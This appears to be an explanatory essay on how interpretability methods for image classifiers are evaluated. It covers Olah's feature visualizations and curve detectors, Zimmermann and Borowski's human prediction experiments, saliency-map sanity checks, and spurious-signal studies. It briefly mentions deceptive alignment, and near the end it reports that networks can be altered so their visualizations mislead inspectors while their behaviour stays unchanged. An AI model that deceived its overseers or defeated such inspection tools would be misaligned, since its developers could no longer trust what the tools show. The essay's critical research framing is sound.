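# Roland Zimmermann's case for testing interpretability methods with human experiments

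## Feature visualization and Olah's case for interpretability as a natural science

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, how a neural network turns its input into its output. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose constants, the weights, are learned from data, so even the people who built a network do not know what any given part of it computes. For networks that classify images, researchers often explain a part by showing pictures that make it respond strongly, but they disagree about how much these pictures explain. Roland Zimmermann and his co-authors, most of them at the University of Tübingen, argue that an explanation has to help people predict the network's behaviour, and that experiments with human participants can test whether it does. Chris Olah, who developed much of this technique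 and now works at the AI company Anthropic, studies a network more as a biologist studies an organism, and asks first whether a statement about it is true.

### Units, activations and natural examples

Much of the argument concerns one network, InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, which Google researchers built in 2014. It sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection that includes about a hundred kinds of dog. InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, in which each layer slides small filters over the previous layer's output. For each position in the image, a filter produces one number, a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer, with negative results set to zero. The full grid of these numbers is called a channel.

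In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use "unit" to mean one channel with its numbers averaged over the image. The word can also mean a single neuron, and Olah often writes "neuron" where Zimmermann writes "unit". A unit's activation is the number it outputs for a given image, and a high number means a strong response.

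An easy way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, called natural examples. A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a computer adjusts pixel by pixel until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Google Research's 2017 blog post *Feature Visualization* shows that these images contain edges in GoogLeNet's early layers, then textures and patterns, and parts of objects in deeper layers.

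### From noise to image

In the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) the task takes this form:

x* = arg maxₓ a(θ, x)

Here x is the image (a grid of colour values), θ is the network's weights, and a is the activation of the chosen unit. The weights stay fixed while the image changes. The result, x*, is the image that activates the unit most.

The blog post announced a longer article, also called *Feature Visualization*, that gave the method its best-known form in the online journal Distill. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) start from random noise. For every pixel, they compute the derivative of the activation, which is how much the activation would rise if that pixel's value rose a little. They then change all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeat. This process is called gradient ascent, and most of the images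 in the article took 2,560 steps.

This basic procedure does not work, because the image fills with fine-grained noise that strongly activates the unit but means nothing to a viewer. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert connected the noise with adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny alterations that make a network misclassify them. They did not fully understand what causes the noise, but part of the cause seems to be layers that skip or pool positions, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives.

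Their remedy is regularization, an added penalty or constraint that pushes the image towards more natural structure. One method is to penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image at each step, though this also suppresses real edges. Another is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. For the article's own images, they used random shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to five degrees. A third is to train an image generator on real photographs and search only among the images it produces. These images look the most realistic, but it is hard to tell what came from the unit and what came from the generator.

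Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert place all these choices on one scale, from no regularization, which produces adversarial noise, to picking images from a dataset, which is the tightest constraint. So a feature visualization always reflects both the unit and someone's choice of regularizer. They judge these choices mostly by eye, and concede that fair comparisons are hard to make.

### The causal claim

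Searching a dataset is much simpler than optimization, but *Feature Visualization* argues that optimization is worth the trouble because it "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the ...".

Zimmermann and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds only to a dog's eye. Its natural examples will be photographs of dogs, and since these usually show the face as well, a viewer could easily conclude that the unit detects faces. Gradient ascent starts without a face and adds a muzzle or an ear only if that raises the activation, so the synthetic image should show eyes and little else. The 2017 article *Feature Visualization* doesn't use the dog's eye, but it prints four real pairs of this kind, each with natural examples, a synthetic image and a question as its caption. One unit has baseball photographs as its natural examples and a synthetic image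 that suggests stripes. For another, the question is whether the unit detects animal faces or snouts.

The argument conflates a claim about images with a claim about people. The first is that everything in the synthetic image is there because it raised the activation, which is close to true by construction if we ignore the regularizer. The second is that a person who looks at the image will correctly understand what causes the activation. This is a psychological claim, and the article supports it with selected illustrations but no measurements. Zimmermann and colleagues later tested it with human participants.

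One of the article's own cases shows how a single synthetic image can mislead a viewer. For unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, plain gradient ascent gives an image that looks like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then added a term that rewards a set of images for differing from one another, and some of the new images had no eyes. The unit turned out to respond mostly to the texture of fur. Its natural examples supported this, including a photograph of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The first image had therefore included a detail the unit didn't need, which is the kind of error that natural examples are supposed to invite. The diversity term can also introduce unrelated details, and the article gives eyes as an example.

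In "Feature Visualization" (2017), Olah and his co-authors acknowledged that natural examples are more varied and show what activates a unit weakly or moderately as well as at the extreme. They also wrote that feature visualization alone will never give a completely satisfactory understanding. Their position was therefore milder than a claim that synthetic images are better than photographs. Synthetic images supply evidence about causes, and photographs are a check on how one interprets them.

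### *Zoom In* and the curve detectors

Olah's general case came three years later, in an essay from a team at OpenAI. Most interpretability research, write Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, looks for a simple explanation of a whole network's behaviour. They propose to study single neurons and even single weights, for thousands of hours if need be, and they put forward three claims:

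1. Features are the basic unit of a neural network. A feature is a direction in a layer, meaning a weighted combination of neurons, and often it is just one neuron.
2. Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a small piece of the network, often with fewer than a dozen features, and people can study and understand it rigorously.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks and for different tasks.

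Olah and his co-authors call their claims speculative, and compare them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, one of which was badly wrong. Many researchers doubted even the claim about features at the time. Sceptics thought that networks mostly pick up texture and local patterns, and that a unit that looks like an ear detector probably detects something else.

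To meet the doubt, Olah and colleagues take a family of units in the layer mixed3b that seem to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit at a different angle. They offer seven arguments that curves are really what these units detect:

1. Feature visualizations of the units show curves.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a unit most strongly contain curves at the expected angle. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain poorer curves, or curves at a slightly wrong angle.
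3. Artificial images of curves activate the units as expected across many angles, curvatures and backgrounds, while straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly.
4. If one rotates a natural example, the unit's activation fades and the activation of the unit for the next angle rises.
5. One can read a procedure for detecting curves off the weights that feed the units.
6. The later units that draw on the curve detectors respond to things like circles and spirals, where curves matter.
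7. Researchers can set all the weights by hand from their understanding of the procedure, and the handmade detectors behave much like the originals.

This is strong evidence because the arguments can fail in different ways. A misleading regularizer could spoil the feature visualizations but would not affect the rotated photographs. The handmade circuit is probably the hardest to explain away. Olah and colleagues still allow that some other, rare stimulus might also activate the units. The people judging the evidence know the network extremely well, and none of the seven arguments measures whether a person who has only the pictures would reach the right conclusion.

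That matters more for units deeper in the network, where some of the arguments take a lot of work to make. For a unit that seems to detect dog heads in any pose, Olah and colleagues consider a feature visualization plus natural examples quite a strong argument, because the synthetic image shows what causes the unit to activate and the photographs would reveal a second kind of stimulus if there were one. If people read feature visualizations less well than experts suppose, that undermines only one of the seven arguments for the curve detectors but a much larger share of the evidence for the dog-head detector.

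### True statements and useful methods

The circuits are what make this a proposal for a science. For example, the weights from a simple early curve detector to a full one at the same angle form a 5-by-5 grid, with strong positive weights along the shape of a curve and small negative or zero weights around it. Early detectors at the opposing angle inhibit the full detector instead. Olah and colleagues call circuits falsifiable because anyone who claims to understand this one should be able to predict what changing a particular weight will do, and can then make the change and check. For very small circuits, the prediction can be worked out mathematically.

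A statement about a dozen features covers much less than a statement about what the whole network will do, and in 2020 Olah and colleagues could only hope that enough small statements would add up to large ones. Their most elaborate circuit detects left-facing and right-facing dog heads along separate pathways and then merges them, but they left testing it by editing its weights for a future article.

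Olah and colleagues begin the essay's discussion of standards with Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science. Interpretability reminds them of the fields Kuhn described as having no paradigm yet, where researchers do not agree on what to study or how to judge a result. Some researchers, often with a background in deep learning, want a benchmark, a common test that scores methods against one another. Others, from the study of human-computer interaction, want user studies. Olah and colleagues suggest also borrowing from natural science by making falsifiable empirical claims about a particular network. They object that the usual evaluations measure whether a method is useful and seldom test whether the statements it produces are true. The two results can differ, since a misleading picture might help somebody do a job and a correct account of 25 weights might have no practical use.

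Zimmermann's experiments are hard to place in this scheme. They are designed like user studies, but they test a factual claim from *Feature Visualization*, that people can learn about causes from synthetic images.

Researchers still disagree about which question should come first. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that, if solved, would directly help advanced AI go well. Olah has continued to defend research that begins with observation. *Zoom In* closes with the example of the microscope, which did little for science for about fifty years, until Robert Hooke published *Micrographia*, a book of drawings that included the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells changed biology even though it was qualitative.

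In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn (2024) argue against quantifying too early, because a single summary number hides most of the data behind it. They cite Anscombe's quartet, a set of very different datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation. They criticize papers that define a metric, claim it represents some property of interest, and then measure it with great care, when the doubtful step is whether the metric tracks the property at all. In their own work, summary statistics made one technique for extracting features look promising until they inspected the features. Instead of significance tests, they propose "the signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Hooke's cells show such structure, and in their view so do the weights between curve detectors, even if somebody picked them out of hundreds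 of dull cases.

This argument is convincing evidence that something is there, but it helps less in determining what that something is. Olah and Jermyn grant that people could argue over the interpretation of the curve weights, and "this unit detects dogs' eyes" is also an interpretation. They also admit that it is very easy to fool oneself with qualitative research.

### Cats, cars and a change of mind

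*Zoom In* acknowledges that its evidence for universality was anecdotal, since only curve detectors and one other low-level feature had been found in several different networks. It also describes a bigger problem, polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things. Unit 55 of layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, that makes 25 connections, which nobody can examine individually.

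The proposed explanation was superposition, the idea that a network spreads each feature over many neurons so that it can fit in more features than it has neurons. Olah and colleagues supported it with a circuit in which a clean car detector passes its signal to neurons that otherwise detect mainly dogs. A lot of later research relies on this idea, including work on sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a layer's activations as a larger number of features.

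In October 2026 Cammarata, who co-wrote the essay, called these examples errors in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026). He writes that nothing later in the network reads the car signal back out of the dog neurons, so the circuit showed ordinary generalization and no hidden storage. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have in common. *Zoom In* had said that the neuron was not responding to anything cats and cars share, and gave the feature visualization as the evidence.

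Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, presents the essay as a working hypothesis. The same news report quotes sceptics, including Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers it little more than a hunch. The hypothesis has some support from language models, where Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. That does not settle what one unit in InceptionV1 detects. But the two readings of the unit contradict each other, so at some point an expert on this network misread one of its most famous units. The claim about the car circuit was also specific enough for one of its discoverers to go back and reject it, which counts in favour of the natural-science standard.

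### Terms from psychophysics

Zimmermann checks such readings with a method from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how people's judgements depend on controlled stimuli. A classic problem in the field is to find the smallest difference in brightness that a person can reliably notice. People's descriptions of what they see are hard to score, so experimenters often use a forced-choice task, in which the participant must pick one of two options. In Zimmermann's version, the participant first sees reference images, which are meant to explain a unit, and then picks which of two query images activates the unit more strongly.

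Since "don't know" is not an allowed answer, someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time on average, which is the chance level. Over 100 trials, a guesser gets about 50 right, give or take five, so guessing could easily produce a score of 55 but would very rarely produce a score of 70.

A score above chance does not show that the explanation helped. Suppose a grey square covers the only dog in one query image and a patch of empty sky in the other. Most people would guess that losing the dog matters more, even without seeing any reference images. A method must therefore beat a baseline, a simple alternative, before it gets credit for the score. For feature visualizations, the obvious baselines are no explanation and natural examples, which require only a search through the dataset.

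## Zimmermann's position: an explanation should improve what people can predict

Roland Zimmermann completed his doctorate at the University of Tübingen with the thesis *Understanding machine perception* (2024). He worked there with Wieland Brendel. According to a profile by the research programme MATS (*Roland Zimmermann*), he now works at Google DeepMind on ways to test for and mitigate deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' goals.

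Zimmermann developed the case for testing explanations on people with several colleagues, and it is best read as the group's position. They published their first experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020). Brendel had the idea of asking whether people can predict a unit's activation. Judy Borowski, another Tübingen doctoral student, led that project and the 2021 study of causal understanding. She and Zimmermann decided the order of their names on the 2021 paper by coin flip. Zimmermann ran the significance tests for the first study and led the implementation of the second.

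### From understanding to prediction

The group's argument has four steps:

1. Explanations are for people, so a good explanation has to do something for the people who see it.
2. Someone who understands what a unit responds to should be able to predict whether a new image will activate it.
3. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how often it leads people to the right prediction.
4. A score means little by itself, so researchers should also test simple baselines, and they should choose the units at random.

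Brendel's group hopes that understanding networks better will let people diagnose and correct errors, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability*. Borowski and colleagues add that an explanation should serve anyone affected by an algorithm's decision, expert or not. They also cite an earlier experiment in which quality measures computed without human judgement did not match people's rankings of explanations. The prediction task comes from Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, who called it forward simulation. Choosing visualizations at random matters because researchers usually publish the ones that look clearest.

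The weakest step in the argument is using a prediction score to measure understanding. If understanding a unit lets people predict its behavior, then people who fail a fair test of prediction haven't understood the unit. But people who pass may have done so some other way, so a low score is more informative than a high one. Borowski and colleagues call their task only one specific way to measure how informative an explanation is, and they make no claim about other uses, such as comparing two networks.

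### One trial

Borowski and colleagues wanted participants to do as well as possible, so that the score would approximate an upper bound on how much the images help. They therefore took the query images from the two extremes of each unit's activations. They also wanted the result to hold for the network in general, so they sampled units from nine layers of InceptionV1 and showed different photographs to different participants.

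In a typical trial, the participant sits in a darkened room, 60 centimetres from a screen. The right side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate the unit strongly, and the left side shows nine that activate it as little as possible. Two query images appear between them, both real photographs from a set of 50,000. One is among the 20 that activate the unit least, and the other ranks between 91st and 110th by how strongly it activates the unit. The participant decides which of the two also activates the unit strongly, and clicks a number from 1 to 3 beside it to show their confidence. They have no time limit, and a green box marks the correct answer after they respond.

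Borowski described the strongly activating images to people without a technical background as the "favorite images" of a "computer program". Everyone did practice trials first. The researchers included catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image, to check that people were paying attention. Participants missed 2 of the 180 catch trials in the first experiment.

On a project page with nearly the same title (2020), the researchers explain that the task comes down to choosing which central image looks more similar to those on the right. This makes the task easy to explain, but it also means a participant could do well by matching pictures without forming an idea of what the unit detects.

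### Photographs beat synthetic images

Ten people who knew convolutional networks took the first test, on 45 units. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic feature visualizations as references, 92% with natural photographs, and close to chance without any references. They were also less confident with the visualizations than with the photographs, and took about 3.7 seconds longer to reach a correct answer. The result surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs only as a baseline.

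Borowski and colleagues then tested 23 more people (10 experts and 13 lay people) on 80 units and varied how many reference images they saw. Zimmermann and colleagues later repeated the original comparison online with 260 people and fewer units.

| Version of the test | Feature visualizations | Natural examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 experts, nine strong and nine weak references | 82% | 92% |
| 23 experts and lay people, nine strong and nine weak references | 72% | 91% |
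| The same 23 people, one strong reference | 64% (65% in the abstract) | 73% |
| 260 people online, repeating the first comparison | 65% | 84% |

Natural examples scored higher than feature visualizations in every row, by 9 to 19 points. The 82% for feature visualizations looks like a favourable estimate, since later versions with a full set of references gave 72% and 65%. Scores for natural examples fell much less. Different units and participants may explain part of the drop.

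The experts did not do significantly better than the lay people, which the researchers had not expected. With groups this small, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference. "Expert" also meant someone familiar with convolutional networks, and often with feature visualization, not someone who had spent years studying InceptionV1 as Olah's team had. The result does support using ordinary online participants in later experiments.

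Nine of the 45 units in the first test were hand-picked for looking interpretable, most of them from the overview that Olah and his co-authors had published with *Feature Visualization*. People did slightly better on these than on the random units, but the difference was not significant for either kind of reference image alone. It was significant when the researchers pooled the two kinds (p = 0.035), and they concluded that any effect of hand-picking is small. The sample is small, but the result supports Olah against critics who had suspected that the published examples were far clearer than the rest of the network.

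Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate, from −100 to +100, how intuitively the synthetic images for three units explained photographs that activated those units. The average rating was close to neutral and individual ratings varied enormously, even though all three units came from Olah's own overview. A few participants found the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and four said their first gut feeling was the most reliable guide. The researchers were often surprised that participants had found the right answer and did not know how they had done it. Although the task was meant to test understanding, the scores show only that the images contained usable information, not what participants took from them.

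Some units were easy with one kind of image and hard with the other. For a unit in the layer mixed4d, four of the ten participants chose correctly with feature visualizations, while nine did with photographs. For a unit in mixed5b, participants did better with feature visualizations. Ten answers per unit are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that the two kinds of image might work best together, which is how Olah recommended using them.

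### Whether the comparison was fair

An obvious objection is that the query images were photographs, so participants who had photographs as references could compare photographs with photographs. Borowski and colleagues anticipated this and gave two replies. First, explanations are mainly supposed to tell people how units behave on natural inputs, so the test should use natural inputs. Second, advocates of feature visualization often count it as an advantage that the method doesn't rely on natural images, because this supposedly lets it show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If so, the advantage should carry over to photographs.

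The first reply seems right for anyone who wants to know what a network will do with real pictures. But neither reply rules out that people matched the photographs by general resemblance. Suppose a unit responds to a curved edge and its natural examples are mostly bowls. A participant who picks the query image with a bowl in it will usually be right, but will have the wrong idea of what the unit responds to. *Feature Visualization* warned about this kind of mistake, and a test with two quite different photographs is poorly suited to catching it.

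The synthetic images also activate the units roughly ten times as strongly as the photographs do. Borowski and colleagues tried to make the comparison fairer by stopping the optimization early, at the activation level of the photographs. This was impractical because the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful.

### Covering part of the picture

Comments from reviewers and other researchers led the group to a second kind of test. Olah was one of the commenters, and Zimmermann and colleagues thank him on their project page. The new experiment addressed the causal claim directly. If people know which part of an image causes a unit to respond, they should be able to predict how covering that part changes the response.

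For each of 18 units, Zimmermann and colleagues took photographs that activate the unit very strongly. They covered part of each photograph with a plain square 40% as wide as the picture, computed the activation for every possible position, and kept two versions. In one, the square lowers the activation as much as possible, so it probably hides what the unit responds to. In the other, the activation stays as high as possible. The participant sees the original photograph, the two covered versions and a set of reference images, and decides which covered version activates the unit more. Both versions come from the same photograph, so picking the one that generally looks more like the references helps much less than before.

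The researchers recruited 323 people online and compared five conditions:

- nine feature visualizations;
- nine natural examples;
- a mixture of five natural examples and four feature visualizations;
- natural examples blurred everywhere except in the patch that matters most to the unit;
- no reference images.

Each person took part in only one condition, with 18 main trials. Those who saw reference images had to get a whole block of practice trials right before the main trials. The researchers set five checks in advance, including catch trials and a minimum time for reading the instructions. They analysed the responses of the 50 people per condition who passed all five.

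Without reference images, participants were right 60% of the time. With feature visualizations they were right 67% of the time (the abstract gives 68%), and with the other three kinds of reference image, 66% to 67%. Participants did better with any of the four kinds than with none, but no kind was significantly better than another. The margins of error were three to five points, so a small advantage for one kind could have gone undetected, but a large one almost certainly would not have.

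Even the improvement over no references is less impressive than it looks, because common-sense rules that use no information about the unit score almost as well. The researchers calculated that always choosing the version in which the main object is less hidden gives 63%, as does always choosing the version in which the square covers the plainer area. People who saw the visualizations scored about four points higher.

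The real margin may be smaller still. Three of the authors had labelled the main objects by hand, and the 63% is the average of their separate scores. A majority vote among the three would have scored 70%, which is higher than the participants scored with any kind of reference image. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a vote among three people cancels out individual mistakes, but it suggests that much of this task is noticing what stands out in a photograph.

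Carelessness probably doesn't explain the participants' low scores. Borowski and Zimmermann took the whole test and did only one to six points better, although they had designed it and had seen the same photographs several times. Their scores suggest that the test can show only a small difference between a good explanation and a poor one. In some trials the two covered versions activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do worse when the difference in activation was small.

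A large square is also a coarse way to intervene on an image. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that its fixed size and shape limit how precisely it can cover the part that matters. They did check whether the squares made the photographs too unnatural for the network, and for 97.8% of the images, the network's five most likely categories still overlapped with those for the uncovered photograph. But the problem of precision remains. Suppose a unit responds to a dog's eye and not to its whole face. Unless the face fills most of the photograph, a square that covers the eye will also cover much of the face, so a participant who wrongly believes the unit detects faces will give the same answer as one who knows it detects eyes. The experiment could therefore miss the distinction that feature visualizations are supposed to make clear.

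Natural examples had a clear lead when participants compared two different photographs, but that lead disappeared here. One possible reason is that general resemblance had been helping them, as the objection about fairness suggested. Another is that all the scores here were within a few points of each other. The experiments can't separate these explanations, but either way, the first study doesn't show that photographs give people a better understanding of what causes a unit to respond.

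### Consequences for Olah's position

The results count against the claim that feature visualizations give people a special insight into causes. The group designed a task to test for that advantage and found no sign of it. Olah could still be right that optimization separates causes from correlates in the image itself, but that separation would be of little use to a person who has only the pictures, at least at the scale of a large square.

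Borowski's dissertation, *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics* (2022), concludes that "different claims have to match the experiment". This principle limits what Olah can claim, but it also limits what these experiments can show against his work on circuits. His team's case for curve detectors rests on several independent arguments, including rotated photographs and weights set by hand, and participants in these experiments saw none of that evidence.

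The two sides are also closer than the papers' titles suggest. Borowski and colleagues describe Olah's natural-science approach as one of several directions for the field, alongside quantitative evaluation, and thank him for clarifications. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues write that feature visualizations undoubtedly have an important place in interpretability. *Feature Visualization* told readers to use natural examples to check their predictions about what activates a unit.

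The mixed condition comes closest to that advice, and it produced no gain over either kind of image alone. But it differs greatly from how Olah's team works. Participants saw nine images, all from the top of the unit's activation range, typically answered within ten seconds, and could not search the dataset for more. An investigator following the advice would form a hypothesis from the synthetic images and then search the dataset for photographs that might disprove it, including ones that activate the unit only moderately.

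Still, people who saw both kinds of picture together chose wrongly in about a third of the trials. That should worry anyone who relies on these pictures without further evidence, as Olah's team partly did for its dog-head detector.

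## Critics who call for other tests: Doshi-Velez, Kim, Adebayo and others

Zimmermann's group took its prediction task from an essay by Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist at Harvard, and Been Kim, who now works at Google DeepMind. The essay also described several other ways to test an explanation, and later critics have added more. Some of these tests need no human participants, while others require people to do much more than predict what activates a unit.

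### Three levels of evaluation

People need explanations, argue Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. Nobody needs one from a machine that sorts mail by postal code. But nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail either, so an explanation of how it decides could reveal problems that testing missed. At the time, researchers largely judged explanations on the principle that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of evaluation instead:

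- **Real tasks with the people who do them.** For example, doctors diagnose patients with the help of the explanation. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by another person helps them.
- **Simplified tasks with people.** Lay participants do something that keeps the essence of the real task but is cheaper to run.
- **Proxies without people.** A formula stands in for human judgement, such as how few variables a model uses. This makes most sense after human experiments have validated the proxy.

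Zimmermann's experiments belong to the middle level. In forward simulation, one of the tasks Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest for that level, a person sees an explanation and an input and predicts the output. Choosing between two photographs is a simplified version of this. In counterfactual simulation, another of their tasks, the person also sees the output and says what would change it. The experiment with covered photographs is similar but easier, because participants only compare two changes that the researchers have already made.

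It is less clear which real task these experiments simplify. Few people's work involves deciding which of two photographs activates a channel more strongly, so we can't tell from a good score whether the pictures would help an engineer or a doctor. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted researchers to study how simplified tasks relate to real ones by collecting results for many methods on many real tasks and looking for what the tasks have in common. They expected the user's expertise and the time available to matter. A scientist might study an explanation for hours, while someone at a hospital bedside has to understand it quickly. Zimmermann's participants answered quickly, more like the bedside user than the scientist.

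Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, also call for controlled experiments with people, but their main complaint is that researchers trust their intuitions and rarely turn them into hypotheses that could fail. They give the example of a neuron that responds to random noise. A search for its ideal input may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that activate it in practice. They also question whether single units matter much. In their earlier experiments, networks trained to have units less selective for particular classes worked about as well, and sometimes better. This is a problem for both Olah and Zimmermann, because people could learn to predict a unit perfectly even if the network hardly depends on it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judged that research on causes and mechanisms comes closer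 to the standard Leavitt and Morcos set, though the hypotheses in that research are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

The best-known test without participants concerns saliency maps. A saliency map explains a single decision with a picture, the same size as the input, that marks how much each pixel mattered to the network's output. The simplest kind, the gradient, is ∂S/∂x, the derivative of the network's score for a class (S) with respect to the image (x). Gradient ascent also uses derivatives with respect to the image, but of a unit's activation instead of a class score.

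Other methods process the gradient to get a cleaner picture. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies that map by the output of Guided Backpropagation.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) asked in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They devised two tests that any trustworthy method must pass, although passing doesn't prove a method right.

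1. **Weight randomization.** Take a trained network and replace its weights with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back to the input. This destroys whatever the network had learned about birds, so a map that explained how it recognized a bird should change.
2. **Label randomization.** Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 may carry the label 7, and train a new network until it has memorized more than 95% of them. Its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

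The gradient and GradCAM passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. With shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation's maps changed but still marked most of the digit as important.

After randomization, the maps from two other methods, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image, no longer matched the originals in which pixels counted for the class and which against it. But the outline of the bird was still visible, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the maps for real explanations.

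Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness and doesn't use the network. Its output looked strikingly similar to some of the maps. The researchers explained this similarity for a network with a single convolutional layer, where the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the filter positions around it are active. In a region of even brightness, this pattern is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant and only the edges stand out.

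A careless human experiment could miss this failure. If people see a map that outlines a bird and predict that the network will answer "bird", they will usually be right, even if the map has no connection with the network. They would also be right without the map, which is why Zimmermann's insistence on a baseline matters. The randomization tests find the problem with less effort and also show its source.

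However, a failed check is less conclusive than it first seemed, because the result depends on the task, as *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed. When images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. In a photograph of a single bird, good and bad methods probably have much the same thing to highlight. Researchers still use the weight test on new kinds of network, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

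### Finding a fault that nobody has pointed out

In later work with Been Kim, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues set a harder task in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They asked whether explanations would help an engineer notice that a network relies on a spurious signal the engineer doesn't know about. For example, a network that diagnoses arthritis from knee X-rays might rely on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image, which predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection with the disease.

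They planted the faults themselves, in networks that estimated age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. The signal was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with the same class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the signal to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it moved fewer than 10%.

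They tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, a ranking of the training images that most influenced a decision, and TCAV. Been Kim helped develop TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user has to name, such as stripes.

The saliency maps could reveal the tag when the researchers knew to look for it. On the hand X-rays, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 means identical. But maps from sound networks, which ignored the tag, scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so an engineer could easily raise a false alarm. The maps did not reliably reveal the blur, and TCAV failed to detect it even when the researchers tested for it specifically.

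Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate dog-breed networks from 1 (definitely would not recommend it for use) to 5 (definitely would). They told one group about possible spurious signals and left the other group uninformed. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound network, uninformed | Faulty network, uninformed | Sound network, informed | Faulty network, informed |
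|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only informed people given TCAV rejected the faulty network. Saliency maps and TCAV led uninformed people to rate the faulty network a point lower than the sound one, but their rating of 3 was neutral and would hardly stop anyone from using the network. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) used a different measure and reached a milder conclusion, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious signals.

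This is much harder than predicting a unit's response. Zimmermann's participants knew exactly what they had to decide, because the researchers had chosen the unit and the images, while Adebayo's had to work out for themselves what might be wrong. Adebayo's study did not include feature visualization, which might have one advantage. It could in principle show a tag to someone who had never thought of looking for one, whereas a saliency map can only highlight a tag if the image contains one.

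Zimmermann cites *HIVE*, a study led by Sunnie Kim of Princeton (not Been Kim), in support of human-centred evaluation. Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each to test whether explanations help people tell a network's right answers from its wrong ones. They left out methods that explain a network in general, which would include feature visualization.

GradCAM had passed Adebayo's sanity checks, which test whether a method depends on the network as it should, but Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that it did little to help people catch the network's mistakes. When shown its maps, participants believed 72% of the network's correct answers about bird species and 67% of its incorrect ones. In another task, they saw four possible answers, each with its own map, and had to pick the correct one. They picked correctly 71% of the time when the network was right,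 but only 26% of the time when it was wrong, and guessing would give 25%. The researchers also found almost no correlation between participants' confidence and three automatic measures of how well the maps located the object.

### Whether networks process visualizations like photographs

Been Kim and Zimmermann brought the two lines of criticism together in *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), written with Robert Geirhos, Blair Bilodeau and Wieland Brendel. They show that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its feature visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs hardly changes. Since most networks have not been tampered with, they also devised a sanity check for ordinary ones.

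The check uses the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for one ImageNet class and there is no doubt about what it should respond to. If the visualization for "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate many of the same units on its way through the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues recorded the activations in every layer and calculated how well their rank order agreed between two images. They put the result on a scale:

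similarity = (v − d) / (s − d)

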